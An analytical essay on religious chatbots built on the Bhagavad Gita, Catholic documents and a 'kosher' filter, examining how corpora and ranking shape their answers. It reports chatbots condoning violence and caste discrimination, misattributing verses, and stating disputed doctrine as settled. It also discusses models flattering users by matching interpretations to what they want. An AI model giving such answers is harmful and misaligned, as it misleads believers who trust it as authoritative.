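Ali gave the chatbots more than 120 prompts and also found replies that condoned violence. Vineet's chatbot replied that disbelievers are "misguided and doomed to destruction". When Ali asked him why, Vineet pointed to the text. "The setup for the Gita is very strange," he said, because it is set on a battlefield, with two cousins fighting and a lot of bloodshed. Kasliwal agreed that the scripture influenced such answers more than the developer did, and said that a bot will allow violence if its scripture does.

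They are right that any Gita chatbot has to include Krishna telling Arjuna to fight. However, their explanation assumes that this command also applies to the user, and commentators have disputed for centuries whether it applies to anyone but Arjuna.

Ali gives a parallel case from Islam. Ask Quran, a chatbot that drew on the Quran, caused controversy in early 2023 by advising users to "kill the polytheist". The words are close to the command in Quran 9:5, which concerns the polytheists of Arabia once the sacred months have passed, but they leave out the exceptions in the verses on either side. Verse 9:4 exempts polytheists who have kept their treaties with the Muslims, and 9:6 requires Muslims to protect any polytheist who asks for asylum. Many commentators confine the command to the treaty-breaking tribes of Muhammad's day, though some medieval jurists read it much more broadly.

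The Gita chatbots also answered questions that the Gita does not address. Ali found that most of them gave favourable answers about Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist organisation. One described the organisation as seeing all beings as equal and discriminating against none. Krishna says something very similar about himself in verse 9.29, so the model may have applied a description of God to a political movement. Kasliwal blamed developers who were too lazy, careless or short of time to block such questions.

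There is less evidence on caste, and it comes from an online discussion in 2023 in which users compared replies. When one user asked whether it was right for lower castes to expect equal treatment, the reply was no, on the grounds that the Gita gives each caste its own duties. Others who typed the same question were told, in Krishna's voice, that all beings are equal. Both sets of replies cited verse 4.13. The users may not all have been on the same website, and a language model's answers can vary between attempts, but someone who asked only once had no way of seeing that others had received the opposite answer.

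### Four readings of the same verses

Krishna first explicitly tells Arjuna to fight in verse 2.18, after explaining that bodies die and the self does not. Shankara, who wrote the oldest commentary that survives in full, denies that this is a command. He writes that Arjuna had already come to the field to fight and had stopped because grief and confusion overwhelmed him, and that Krishna only removes this obstacle. Shankara reads the book as leading in the end to knowledge of the self and the renunciation of action, and he holds that 2.18 creates no new duty to fight.

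Bal Gangadhar Tilak, a leader of the independence movement, wrote his *Gita Rahasya* in a British prison in Burma to argue against this emphasis on renunciation. He argued that Krishna asks for energetic action in the world, without attachment to its results, until the end of one's life. He considered non-violence a high duty but allowed exceptions, such as killing a murderous attacker. Tilak had already drawn a political conclusion from Krishna's teaching in an 1897 speech about Shivaji, the Maratha king who killed the general Afzal Khan at a meeting under truce. He said that Krishna teaches us to kill even our teachers and kinsmen, and that a person who acts without desire for the results is not to blame. Prosecutors used the published report of that speech to convict him of sedition.

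Mohandas Gandhi came to the opposite conclusion about violence from the same idea of unattached action. In the introduction he wrote in 1929 to his own translation, he says that from his first reading he took the battle as a picture of the struggle within the human heart. He grants that the letter of the text lets a person make war and still renounce the fruits. But forty years of trying to live by the Gita had persuaded him that perfect renunciation is impossible without perfect non-violence. Nathuram Godse, who shot him in 1948, cited Arjuna's killing of his kinsmen when he defended himself in court. (One of the chatbots that Ali tested refused to discuss Godse.)

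B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, was born into a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable. His essay "Krishna and His Gita", published after his death, rejects the allegorical reading. He thinks Krishna means what he says about war and that the argument is terrible. He writes that a lawyer who defended an accused murderer by saying the victim's soul was still alive would end up in a lunatic asylum.

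These four also disagree about *varna*, the division of society into Brahmins (priests and scholars), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (farmers and traders) and Shudras (servants). In 4.13 Krishna says that he created the four classes according to qualities and actions. Modern Hindus often quote the verse to argue that merit, not birth, determines a person's class. Shankara did not read it that way. He assigns a mixture of three natural qualities to each class. In his comment on 18.41, where Krishna returns to the subject, Shankara explains that a person's nature may come from tendencies formed in earlier lives. He adds that the verse mentions Shudras separately because they are not entitled to study the Veda, the oldest Hindu scripture.

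Tilak regarded the four classes as the arrangement of one society. He thought Krishna's teaching would still hold under a different arrangement, and that people should carry out whatever duties fell to them there. Gandhi defended varna as late as 1936, in a published reply to Ambedkar, as the law that each person should earn a living by following their ancestral calling. He insisted that no calling was higher than another and condemned untouchability. Ambedkar considered the talk of qualities a poor philosophical excuse for hierarchy, because three qualities could not produce four classes. Shankara had avoided that difficulty by combining the qualities, so that warriors and traders shared the same dominant quality but differed in the secondary one.

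Ambedkar is therefore closer to Shankara than to Gandhi on what the text means, though he judges the text very differently from Shankara. He became a Buddhist in 1956, and some Hindus would call his reading an attack from outside Hinduism. But he was writing about a scripture that others had used to fix his place in society, and many Hindus from the same castes share his objections.

A chatbot that answers "yes, if it is your dharma" to a question about killing gives roughly Tilak's reading without his conditions, while one that tells the user the real enemy is within gives Gandhi's. No Hindu authority has ruled out either reading, so neither answer is an error about settled teaching, as approving baptism with Gatorade is, but a chatbot is wrong to present either one as Krishna's own last word.

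### A verse without its commentary

Suppose a user asks a Gita chatbot whether it is right to kill to protect dharma. A similarity search would probably rank verse 2.31 near the top, because in it Krishna says that a warrior has nothing better than a righteous battle. The model would then receive a sentence or two about battle and duty. It would not receive the surrounding story, in which war comes only after Krishna has gone to the other side as a peace envoy and failed, or Shankara's interpretation that Krishna's words telling Arjuna to fight are not a command. Lubna Yusuf, a lawyer and writer on AI in Mumbai, told CBC that a bot gives "a literal answer and that's the danger".

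The search can also mix up the speakers. In the same online discussion, a user who presented himself as a Brahmin asked how to stop a Shudra neighbour from using his plates. The chatbot advised him to explain kindly the importance of the caste system and cited 1.41 and 1.42, on the evils that follow when the classes mix. Arjuna speaks those verses while arguing that he should not fight, and Krishna first responds by rebuking him. Krishna himself mentions the mixing of classes in 3.24, which would have been a better citation for the chatbot's advice. But a system that stores verses without their speakers will keep confusing Arjuna's arguments with Krishna's teaching.

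The remark about doomed disbelievers probably comes from verse 4.40, which would give it a similar history. In that verse, Krishna says that a doubter without faith is lost. Two verses later, he tells Arjuna to cut out the doubt in his own heart with the sword of knowledge. The passage describes spiritual failure and its cure, but it sounds like a threat without the later verse.

At other times the chatbots quote a verse that is not in the Gita. One of the replies in favour of caste equality quoted Krishna on the bee that collects honey from many flowers and cited 4.21, which is about acting without desire. The paper *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthanatrayi with Sankara's Bhasya* (2026), which presents a reading aid for texts including the Gita, names "confident error" as the danger of language models in Sanskrit. Human teachers make such mistakes too. A Hindu priest whom Ali calls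 Ravi Tiwari recited a famous line in which non-violence is the highest dharma and so is violence in the service of dharma. The first half occurs several times in the *Mahabharata*, but the second half is not in the standard editions.

Adding one commentary to the corpus would supply context, but it would also introduce the views of that commentator's school. *Darshana Graph* (Bose, 2026) measured how often various commentators openly refute an opponent by searching for stock phrases such as "this view is untenable". These appeared in 7.2% of Shankara's passages and 0.3% of Prabhupada's. Bose calls the method crude, and it would miss many of Prabhupada's attacks on the non-dualists, which he phrases differently. Still, the result suggests that a model given a few passages from a single commentary may have no indication that a rival reading exists.

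Bose's own collection shows what a better corpus could look like. Each record holds one verse with whatever commentaries exist on it, labelled by author and school. About 8,500 of the Hindu and Jain records are arranged this way, covering eighteen commentators. Bose complains that most digital resources present one translation with one point of view. His example is the opening line of the *Brahma Sutras*, another text on which all the schools of Vedanta comment. It reads "now, therefore, the inquiry into Brahman", or ultimate reality. Shankara takes "now" to mean after certain spiritual preparations, while Ramanuja takes it to mean after the study of religious duty.

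A chatbot that searched such records would retrieve the disagreement along with the verse. Developers have had a simpler version for years in the Gita Supersite at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, which displays several commentaries side by side. Neither resource would cover everything. The commentators Bose compares all write from within traditional schools, and someone would still have to add Ambedkar by hand.

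### The word "kliba"

In Times Special's *Ask Krishna Anything?* (2023), the mythologist Devdutt Pattanaik tested GitaGPT by asking why Krishna calls Arjuna a *kliba* in verse 2.3. He likes to put the same question to missionaries who try to sell him the Gita on the roadside. A kliba is a man who is in some way not quite manly. Pattanaik says the word can mean gay, trans, queer, eunuch or hermaphrodite. A simpler reading is that Krishna is telling a reluctant soldier to be a man.

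GitaGPT, speaking as Krishna, answered that Arjuna's behaviour was cowardly and unbecoming of a warrior. Pattanaik accepted this as a start, though he noted that unmanly and cowardly are different. The chatbot then quoted 2.32, on the happiness of warriors to whom battle comes unsought, which Krishna speaks only later in the dialogue. So Pattanaik asked it to define kliba. It replied that a kliba is someone with no sexual attraction to the opposite sex, and that this is no sin but can disrupt "the natural order of society".

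The second reply picks one modern meaning, adds a moral judgement and presents both as a definition. It leaves out eunuchs, impotence and the plain soldierly insult that the chatbot had used just before. It also leaves out that Arjuna, in the *Mahabharata*, has recently spent a year hiding at a royal court disguised as a eunuch who teaches dancing, which makes the taunt more hurtful to anyone who knows the epic.

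Pattanaik then tried an OpenAI model, which denied that Krishna calls Arjuna a *kliba* in the Gita. He counts this as simply wrong. The Sanskrit partly supports the model, because Krishna tells Arjuna not to give way to *klaibya*, the related abstract noun, and does not explicitly call him a *kliba*. But a useful answer would have explained the connection between the two words, and this one would have left a user thinking that the whole subject had no basis in the text.

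A commentary doesn't always help. Shankara passes over the early verses and begins his detailed explanation at 2.11, so a chatbot with all of his work would find nothing in it about 2.3. Translators have to choose an English word, and Prabhupada chose "impotence". For this verse, the range of meanings comes from dictionaries and the rest of the epic, which a corpus of the Gita alone doesn't include.

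Pattanaik also asked GitaGPT directly whether it is okay to be gay. It replied that there was "no one answer", that people must live by dharma, and that someone who believes being gay is part of their dharma may be gay. He was pleasantly surprised, though he didn't believe the answer was Krishna's. The answer hardly fits with the chatbot's warning shortly before about the order of society. It also comes closest to indicating disagreement, but attributes it to personal belief. A user would not learn from it that Hindu teachers differ on the matter, or who they are.

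Three questions to one chatbot show that a user's wording could determine which attitude to homosexuality it expressed in Krishna's name. That is too small a sample to establish how "terrible", in Pattanaik's word, these products were in general.

### Who uses them now

Before closing GitaGPT, Vineet looked at what people had been asking. He told Open that he had expected questions about religion but found ones about failing marriages and family troubles, and then stopped reading. Sahu, whose gitagpt.in has since added Rama, Buddha and Ganesha, also reports that people ask about careers and private life.

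This fits what users later told reporters and researchers. AP's *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes a family in Chennai whose 27-year-old daughter died in a car crash. A well-known guru told the mother that the death was the work of karma and a chance to connect with her inner nature. The family turned to ChatGPT, which the dead woman's aunt found easier because it was "not judging you". They have since found a kinder guru, but the aunt said he has limited time.

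For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed fifteen Hindus in Bangladesh between 2024 and 2026. A 52-year-old woman who had never studied the scriptures deeply used AI to find verses relevant to stress at the office or family expectations, and called it "kind of like a bridge". A 31-year-old man valued being able to ask religious questions without social judgement, and brought up caste norms to explain why.

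This access matters in a tradition that has kept some people away from its texts. But the same interviewees complained that AI oversimplified Hindu theology and misrepresented their regional practice. The fifteen interviewees are a small group, and they may not have used most of the chatbots the paper gives as examples.

The chatbots now reach people beyond enthusiasts. In 2026 the conglomerate Reliance Industries showed AI versions of Krishna and Arjuna at a summit in Delhi, where, according to Saamana's *‘एआय’मध्ये अवतरले भगवान कृष्ण अन् अर्जुन!* (2026), they took questions such as what dharma is and what one should do on seeing injustice. The question about injustice is Arjuna's own problem, and the four readers above would each have answered it differently. Coutinho's *OMG! AI’ve Got A Godly Advice* (2026) reports experts' warnings about privacy and emotional dependence, which are reasonable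 given that people consult these chatbots about their marriages.

It is hard to establish whether the chatbots still say that killing for dharma is acceptable, because no one seems to have published a repeat of the 2023 questions on the current versions. The answers have very likely changed, since OpenAI retired its main GPT-3 models in January 2024 and any chatbot that survived must now run on a different model. Newer models are generally more cautious about violence and discrimination. They can also process the whole Gita and several commentaries at once, so there is no longer a technical reason for the chatbots to work from a handful of verses without commentary.

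A more cautious chatbot would not necessarily present more interpretations. Das and colleagues argue that language models tend to give confident, single, personalised answers, and that their tendency to agree with users is a particular risk in religion. A system that adapts to what the user wants becomes most persuasive just when it should mention that interpreters disagree. A chatbot might give Tilak's view of the Gita to someone looking for permission to fight and Gandhi's to someone looking for peace, presenting each as the plain meaning of the text. This is a prediction, which could be tested by asking a chatbot the same question with different hints about the answer the user wants.

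### Correction without a central authority

Sahu expressed no doubts about his chatbot to the AP, asking, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, told the AP that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it and is otherwise "just words on a page". Vandana Poddar, a worshipper in Mumbai who attends a weekly class on the Gita, made a similar point to CBC three years earlier, calling interpretation "the backbone of this text".

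Hindu teachers mostly accept that chatbots can inform people but deny that they can do a guru's work. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026) quotes Swami Sarvapriyananda, a monk, who allows that AI may help with information and insight but says that it "can't actually transmit spirituality". Balgovind Das, a vice president of ISKCON in Pune, told Ali in 2023 that knowledge is beneficial whether it comes from a book or a chatbot, but that a bot cannot know why a person is asking. Vineet had built GitaGPT on the edition by ISKCON's founder, but Das is not quoted as objecting to the edition's use or asking for credit.

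Aaryaa Joshi, a Sanskrit researcher in Pune, wanted developers to have experts review the replies and to keep politicians out of them. Tiwari, the priest, said that an open-ended question should get several interpretations. He admitted that such an answer would be long and difficult to put together, but said it would "do the religion justice". His request is more telling because he is a non-dualist with firm views of his own on when killing is permissible.

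None of these people could make a developer listen. Catholic Answers had a reputation among Catholics to protect and changed Father Justin within two days. Vineet answered to no Hindu institution, and his project ended because of the bill from OpenAI. He thought his rivals' bots were "extremely dangerous" because they pretended to be Krishna and their makers could inject an ideology into them. His own bot, however, addressed users as "my child". Bhagavad Gita AI carried a small-print warning that an answer "may not be factually correct". Vineet doubted that such reminders have much effect when the bot still talks like a god.

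In practice, the developers of these chatbots and the companies that supply the models have the power to correct them. If a Gita chatbot has stopped approving of killing, an engineer in California may be more responsible than any Hindu. Organised groups can also press for changes, and they need not be representative of Hindus. Pattanaik recalls in Times Special that a right-wing group campaigned against his book on the Gita because he doesn't know Sanskrit. He wonders what the same group would make of chatbots that rely on free English translations.

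Because Hinduism has no central body, there is also no official reading of the Gita for a developer to load. This is an argument for presenting several interpretations side by side, and it makes a single answer in Krishna's voice harder to defend than a single answer from the Catholic Church. Another solution is to limit a chatbot to one teacher's teachings. The guru Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, has an app that answers from a database of his own teachings. The Self-Realization Fellowship, which Paramahansa Yogananda founded in 1920, wants guardrails that would keep any AI tool within Yogananda's teaching before it goes ahead with one.

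Yogananda's commentary interprets the battlefield as largely an inner one, so a tool that kept to that commentary would give a single answer on violence, close to Gandhi's. But users would know the answer was Yogananda's, and the fellowship's monks would have the knowledge and authority to correct the tool when it went wrong.

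## Choosing the documents: official teaching, reformers and minority views

The developers of the Gita chatbots gave them one scripture and little or nothing by people who have argued over its meaning. Magisterium AI, by contrast, draws on thousands of Church documents. Longbeard, a Catholic technology company, released it in July 2023 to answer questions about Catholicism. It isn't presented as a character, so it avoids the trouble that Father Justin's persona caused. Its answer on a disputed matter depends largely on which documents Longbeard has included and which of those the system passes to the model.

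### What the corpus holds

Matthew Harvey Sanders, who founded Longbeard, grew up Protestant and became a Catholic as a student. According to Forbes Croatia's *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a*, Google often gave him contradictory answers about his new religion, and he couldn't ring his priest with every question. His chatbot runs on two general models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT, and draws on more than 32,000 Catholic texts.

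Magisterium AI's collection grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 in April 2025, according to Ang's *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025). Ang, who works at a pontifical university in Rome, had Longbeard's cooperation and access to feedback from more than 350 users. His study is detailed and favorable to the system.

Theologians do most of the open disagreeing in Catholicism, so their share of the documents matters more than the total. For April 2024, *Catholic chat bot*, from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), gives more than 5,700 magisterial documents and 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. A later copy of Longbeard's home page lists 25,115 and 4,344, and offers the second group in a separate Scholarly Mode. The official documents had more than quadrupled while the works of theology and philosophy had not quite doubled, so the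 theologians' share had shrunk. These counts are a poor guide to the amount of text, because one "document" may be a short papal message and another the whole of Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*.

Magisterium AI must draw on more than the roughly 27,000 Church-connected documents that Brasch describes as its only sources in the Washington Post report *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* Gemini and GPT had already learned from an enormous amount of secular and religious text before Longbeard added anything. An essay in Public Discourse points out that there is not enough exclusively Catholic writing to train a model that sophisticated. Magisterium AI also searches the web at times. When Ang asked whether a Catholic should watch the 2024 film *Conclave*, the reply came largely from web results.

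Each reply ends with references and links to the documents. In a London lecture quoted in New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, Sanders said that the tool "points you back to the primary texts" and that nobody should take an AI's word on faith alone. But the references don't always cover the whole reply. Ang asked about three fifteenth-century papal bulls that let abbots, who were priests and not bishops, ordain their own monks, although canon law reserves ordination to bishops. Magisterium AI attributed the exceptions to the needs of monastic communities, which is plausible, but it cited only the Code of Canon Law, where a user could check the rule but not the explanation.

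Longbeard, a private company, decides which documents go into Magisterium AI, though users can suggest some. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* notes that the Vatican has not formally approved the product, despite its name.

Two American students, Peter and Thomas Cooney, set a stricter rule for a rival called Acutis AI. Angelus News' *‘Acutis AI’ to bring Catholic teaching to artificial intelligence* reports that it may search the web for general questions but must answer questions on faith and morals only from Church texts that the brothers uploaded, including the Catechism, papal encyclicals and the *Summa*. Peter Cooney objected that mainstream chatbots try to be neutral on moral questions and end up contradicting the Church. But the uploaded texts themselves disagree about the death penalty. Aquinas defends executing dangerous offenders in the *Summa*,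 while the current Catechism calls the death penalty inadmissible, so someone still has to decide which text prevails.

### How the system ranks the documents

A search step passes only a few passages to the model. Ang doesn't report the number for Magisterium AI. Fanar-Sadiq's legal module uses at most twelve documents, and Blue Note Logic's *Pipeline* describes a commercial search tool for businesses that supplies eight passages. If Magisterium AI used twelve, a reply would rest on fewer than one in 2,500 of its texts. Including a minority view in the corpus therefore has little effect unless the search also ranks it near the top.

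Similarity to the question is the usual basis for ranking, but a developer can add others. *Authority in RAG Systems* (2025), a guide for engineers, treats the authority of a source as a separate signal. In the simplest version the system adds the two together with fixed weights:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × authority

If someone asks about women deacons, a journal article on exactly that subject might have a similarity of 0.90 and an authority of 0.2, while a paragraph from a Church synod might have 0.75 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) The article ranks first on similarity alone, but the formula gives it 0.69 and the synod paragraph 0.765, which reverses the order. The guide recommends letting a program learn the weights from examples, ideally from what real users found relevant. That is reasonable for a company's product manuals, but in a Catholic tool it would rank teachings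 by their popularity with users.

Ang proposes three priorities for ranking Catholic documents, which suggests that Longbeard's ranking was still fairly simple in 2025. Newer documents should usually come before older ones, as the 1983 Code of Canon Law comes before the 1917 Code. Greater authorities should come before lesser ones, so Aquinas should not rank lower because he wrote long ago. The system should also allow for how an author expressed a truth in his own century.

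He illustrates the last of these with a complaint from July 2023. A user had asked why women cannot be ordained, and Magisterium AI replied with a passage about women's "state of subjection" from the supplement to the *Summa* compiled by Aquinas's disciples. Longbeard's developers fixed this, and by May 2025 the same question brought up the Catechism and *Ordinatio Sacerdotalis*, John Paul II's 1994 letter on priestly ordination, with no mention of subjection. The new reply is a better account of the Church's present reasons. But Catholics who campaign for women priests cite the old reason as evidence that the ban grew out of a belief in women's inferiority, and a user who asks today would no longer see that reason.

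Users have limited control over the ranking. When Ang asked what John Paul II taught in one named document, the system drew only on that document. When he asked about blessings and told it to disregard *Fiducia Supplicans*, the 2023 declaration that allowed informal blessings for same-sex couples, it cited the declaration anyway. A Catholic who wanted to learn from the system how theologians understood blessings before 2023 would have had trouble finding out.

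### How much weight a teaching carries

Theologians grade Catholic teachings by how firmly the Church has committed itself to them, and a Catholic's obligations toward each teaching depend on its grade.

| Grade | What the Church asks of Catholics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dogma | Belief in it as revealed by God | Christ rose from the dead |
| Definitive teaching | Firm and final acceptance | Only men can become priests |
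| Non-definitive teaching | "Religious submission of the intellect and will", which is less than an act of faith | Most of what popes write in encyclicals |
| Prudential judgement | Serious respect, with room to question how it applies principles to the facts | The American bishops' opposition, in 1983, to any first use of nuclear weapons |

Ang treats prudential judgements as part of non-definitive teaching, since they can include what the Vatican calls "contingent and conjectural elements". He also warns against judging a teaching's authority by the occasion on which it is given. The Second Vatican Council (1962–1965) was one of the most solemn kinds of Church gathering, but its bishops said they did not intend to define new doctrines. A pope could in principle define a dogma at a press conference on an aeroplane, if he met the conditions for doing so.

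A search system has difficulty identifying how authoritative a Catholic teaching is, because the sentence that states the teaching seldom states its level of authority. Readers work that out from the kind of document, the wording, and how often popes and bishops have repeated the point, but a retrieved paragraph may include none of this information. Even specialists make mistakes. Ang cites a 2007 text on infants who die unbaptised as "magisterial teaching", but it came from the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians that advises the Vatican and has no authority to issue official Church teaching.

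No published test appears to measure whether Magisterium AI conveys these grades. Two recent benchmarks for general models come close. Kadous and colleagues tied each of their 76 Catholic scenarios to a numbered paragraph of the Catechism. But the Catechism doesn't mark the grade of each of its 2,865 paragraphs, so a model could follow the right one while treating a prudential judgement as dogma. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) sorts its questions by how central a doctrine is to Christianity. On a question about the Trinity, it penalises models that relativise the doctrine, requires them to "avoid false consensus" and allots 15% of the score to honest comparison of views. But a doctrine can have a high grade without being central to Christianity. The exclusion of women from the priesthood is a definitive Catholic teaching, and many other Christians ordain women without thinking they have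 left Christianity.

Ang's question about capital punishment shows how Magisterium AI handles a change in teaching. He quoted the Catechism's revised paragraph beside Aquinas's defence of execution and asked how to reconcile them. Magisterium AI replied that doctrine had developed with a deeper appreciation of human dignity, and that modern states have other ways to protect the public. ChatGPT gave a similar answer, and Gemini declined to respond. Ang considers Magisterium AI's reply thoughtful, but the excerpts he prints do not include any assessment of how authoritative the new teaching is. They also leave out the public appeal in 2018 by dozens of Catholic scholars and clergy, who urged the cardinals to have Pope Francis withdraw it. Those critics were conservatives, so a system that favours the latest official text can leave out traditionalists as well as reformers.

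### The question of women deacons

Deacons are ordained ministers who may preach, baptise and officiate at weddings but cannot celebrate Mass or hear confessions. The early Church had women called deacons or deaconesses, and historians disagree about whether their ordination was the same sacrament that men received.

Zagano (2025), an American scholar who has long argued for women deacons, asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about them. It told her that no woman had ever been sacramentally ordained a deacon and that the Church "definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons".

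The second claim is wrong about the grade of ordination, because *Ordinatio Sacerdotalis* concerns priests, not deacons. In October 2024 a worldwide synod of bishops and other Catholics stated in its Final Document that women's access to the diaconate remained an open question, and Pope Francis let the document stand as part of his ordinary teaching. Two weeks after Zagano's article, the Vatican published the conclusions of a study commission that opposed ordaining women as deacons. But even that commission wrote that it was not yet possible to reach a definitive judgement like the one the Church had made on priests.

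Zagano is a party to the dispute, and she goes too far when she writes that the historical claim is "against all evidence", since some respected historians would defend it. Her theological objection is stronger. The chatbot had told her that deacons, like priests and bishops, represent Christ as head of the Church, which would extend the argument against women priests to deacons. But Benedict XVI amended canon law in 2009 to distinguish deacons from priests and bishops on this point.

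By her account, Magisterium AI discussed the synod's Final Document but claimed that the relevant passage referred only to non-ordained ministries. It also cited two recent articles by theologians in a conservative academic journal. It seems to have interpreted the official text through those articles, then presented the result as the Church's definitive teaching. A correct reply would have attributed the view that women cannot be deacons to the many theologians who hold it, and added that the Church had not settled the matter.

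Zagano's complaint that the tool mixes official documents with opinion is in effect a request for stricter ranking by authority. That might have helped her side here, because the most authoritative recent text left the question of women deacons open. A larger corpus could also matter. Religion News Service reports that the Pontifical Oriental Institute in Rome is digitising 1,000 documents from its archives for Magisterium AI, and that its holdings include a major collection of Syriac manuscripts. Such manuscripts may bear on the question, since the fullest surviving version of the *Didascalia*, a third-century church manual that describes the work of women deacons, is in Syriac.

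### Kosher.Chat and the Skver ban

A developer can also control a chatbot's answers without assembling a corpus. In 2023 more than a dozen rabbis of Skver, a Hasidic Jewish community based in New York State, forbade the use of artificial intelligence, naming OpenAI in particular. The Jerusalem Post reports that a friend then suggested to Moishy Goldstein, a rabbi and music producer in Brooklyn, that he release a kosher version. He launched Kosher.Chat within days.

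Goldstein agreed with the rabbis that an ordinary chatbot resembles unfiltered internet access. Such a chatbot may state as fact views on geology, biology, gender or abortion that contradict the Torah. He did not want his chatbot to answer questions of religious law or speak for the Torah. He described it as a "mundane chatbot" for everyday questions, with a filter against answers that oppose Torah values. When asked for a poem about pizza, for example, it left out pepperoni. It relied on what OpenAI's model already contained and on corrections he added after user feedback.

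Kosher.Chat soon went beyond this limit when The Jerusalem Post asked it what "queer" means, a question about an English word. It replied that the word often refers to people who identify as part of the LGBTQ+ community, then added that Judaism "does not condone or support" same-sex relationships and that they break Torah law. OpenAI's own chatbot gave a longer definition that covered gender identity and the word's history as an insult.

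The added sentence is roughly right about Orthodox law, though many Orthodox rabbis would say that the law forbids acts, not an orientation. But it gives only one answer to a question on which Judaism as a whole is divided. Reform rabbis have officiated at same-sex weddings for decades, and Conservative rabbis have been free to do so since the 2000s. Goldstein's users mostly wouldn't regard those rabbis as authorities, and he could fairly have written "Orthodox Judaism". When the newspaper asked whether there are LGBTQ+ people in ultra-Orthodox communities, the chatbot said it was inappropriate to speculate about private lives and repeated the prohibition. The filter had blocked a fact about the community that doesn't depend on how the law is read.

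Asked whether Zionism is a positive movement, Kosher.Chat gave the opinion of one ultra-Orthodox authority, the Lubavitcher Rebbe Menachem Mendel Schneerson, whose movement has its headquarters in Goldstein's neighbourhood. According to the chatbot, he supported Zionism for security reasons but not as a religious matter. Another ultra-Orthodox authority, Joel Teitelbaum, the founding rabbi of the Satmar Hasidim, taught that creating a Jewish state before the Messiah comes is a grave sin. Many religious Zionists believe that the state is the beginning of redemption. All of them appeal to the Torah, so "Torah values" aren't enough to decide which view a filter should let through.

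### Should a Church's chatbot include its critics?

What the Catholic Church teaches is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether Catholics like it. A tool that speaks for a religious body should state that body's teaching. A reply that gave a theologian's dissent the same weight as a definitive teaching would misinform the user about the Church, even if it described Catholic opinion well. Reformers have their own books, journals and websites, and they can build their own chatbots.

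*In Defense of Catholic AI* (Sanders, 2025) replies to an essay by Lily Abadal that warned against using such tools to teach the faith. Sanders argues that most people online are choosing between Magisterium AI and a secular chatbot, since few would otherwise sit down with a priest. He also claims that his system's fidelity to Church teaching "far exceeds the average layperson" and even many clergy, but his letter contains no measurements to support this. The argument about secular chatbots is a good reason for a Catholic chatbot to exist, but it has no bearing on whether that chatbot should mention that Catholics disagree.

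One argument against a corpus of only official texts is that religions change. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described a living tradition as an argument that people carry on over generations, partly about what the tradition is for. Official texts record the state of that argument when they were issued. They seldom give the strongest case for the views that lost, and some of those views are later accepted. A corpus limited to current official texts would therefore leave out arguments that may lead to the next change.

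In a 2024 speech that Ang quotes, Pope Francis called generative AI "reinforcing" because it treats an idea as more valid the more often it finds it repeated. Catholic theologians also treat repetition as a sign of a teaching's weight, but they count deliberate acts by popes and bishops. A sentence that appears ten thousand times in a model's training data may simply have been copied that many times.

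Sanders is developing Longbeard's next product, a model called Ephrem, which Forbes Croatia expects in 2027. In his London lecture he said it will compare a secular model's answer with Catholic sources and tell the user what the world says and what the Church teaches. On women deacons, a user would then see one secular view and one Catholic view, even though the disagreement that matters is among Catholics.

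### A corpus closed in 1950

Catholic teaching on religious liberty is a useful test of both arguments because the outcome is known. Suppose a Catholic in 1950 could have asked a chatbot whether Protestants in Spain had a right to worship in public. Spanish law then allowed non-Catholic worship only in private.

The official texts were clear. Gregory XVI condemned liberty of conscience in 1832 as absurd and erroneous. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the proposition that it was no longer expedient for Catholicism to be the only religion of the state. Later in the century, Leo XIII allowed governments to tolerate other religions in order to avoid a greater evil or secure a greater good. A chatbot working from these documents would have accurately reported, with good citations, their teaching that Protestants had no such right, that a Catholic state could restrict their public worship, and that it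 might tolerate them if circumstances required.

On 7 December 1965, the Second Vatican Council approved *Dignitatis Humanae* by 2,308 votes to 70. In it the bishops declared that every person has a right to religious freedom, in private and in public, within due limits.

John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit, had argued for a change since the 1940s. In 1955 his superiors in Rome told him to stop writing on the subject. Eight years later he came to the council as an expert adviser and helped draft the declaration. A user of the 1950 chatbot would not have learned about him. This supports the case against using only official documents, since the bishops could vote for the new position in 1965 only because theologians had kept developing it while it contradicted official teaching.

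Murray built much of his case from the writings of Leo XIII, so the official texts already contained material for a critic. A search for passages similar to the question would still have returned the condemnations, because it took a scholar years to assemble the other reading. Labelling the teaching's grade of authority would have helped only somewhat. A careful reply could have said that the teaching was not a dogma, but that several popes had repeated it and some theologians of the day thought it irreformable. Choosing Murray also relies partly on hindsight. Most dissenting theologians never see the Church adopt their views, and nobody in 1950 could have known for certain which of them to include.

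Some Catholics deny that the Church reversed itself. The bishops wrote in *Dignitatis Humanae* that they were leaving intact the traditional doctrine that people and societies have a duty towards the true religion. The philosopher Thomas Pink argues that the Church only stopped authorising states to coerce on its behalf. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who led the traditionalist opposition after the council, thought the council had plainly contradicted earlier popes and that the earlier popes were right. A chatbot that described the 1965 declaration as a simple change of mind would take sides in this later dispute.

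The two arguments are easier to reconcile if we separate the corpus from the reply. A chatbot in 1950 could have given the official answer first, said how authoritative it was, as well as anyone could judge, and then mentioned that a few theologians, including Murray, had argued without the Church's approval for a civil right to religious freedom. The developers would have needed to include his articles in the corpus, label them, and set a rule for when to mention them. A user would then have known that there was a dispute and what the Church's position was.

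Shadle (2024), in *Another Conversation with Magisterium AI*, recalls that when he asked the chatbot in 2023 what a historical figure such as Aquinas thought about an issue like religious liberty, its reply reflected current Church teaching. Aquinas held that the Church should not force Jews and pagans to believe, but he also defended handing persistent heretics over for execution. A user who was given the modern teaching as Aquinas's view would have no reason to suspect that the Church had ever taught anything else. Longbeard later added the Scholarly Mode for such historical questions.

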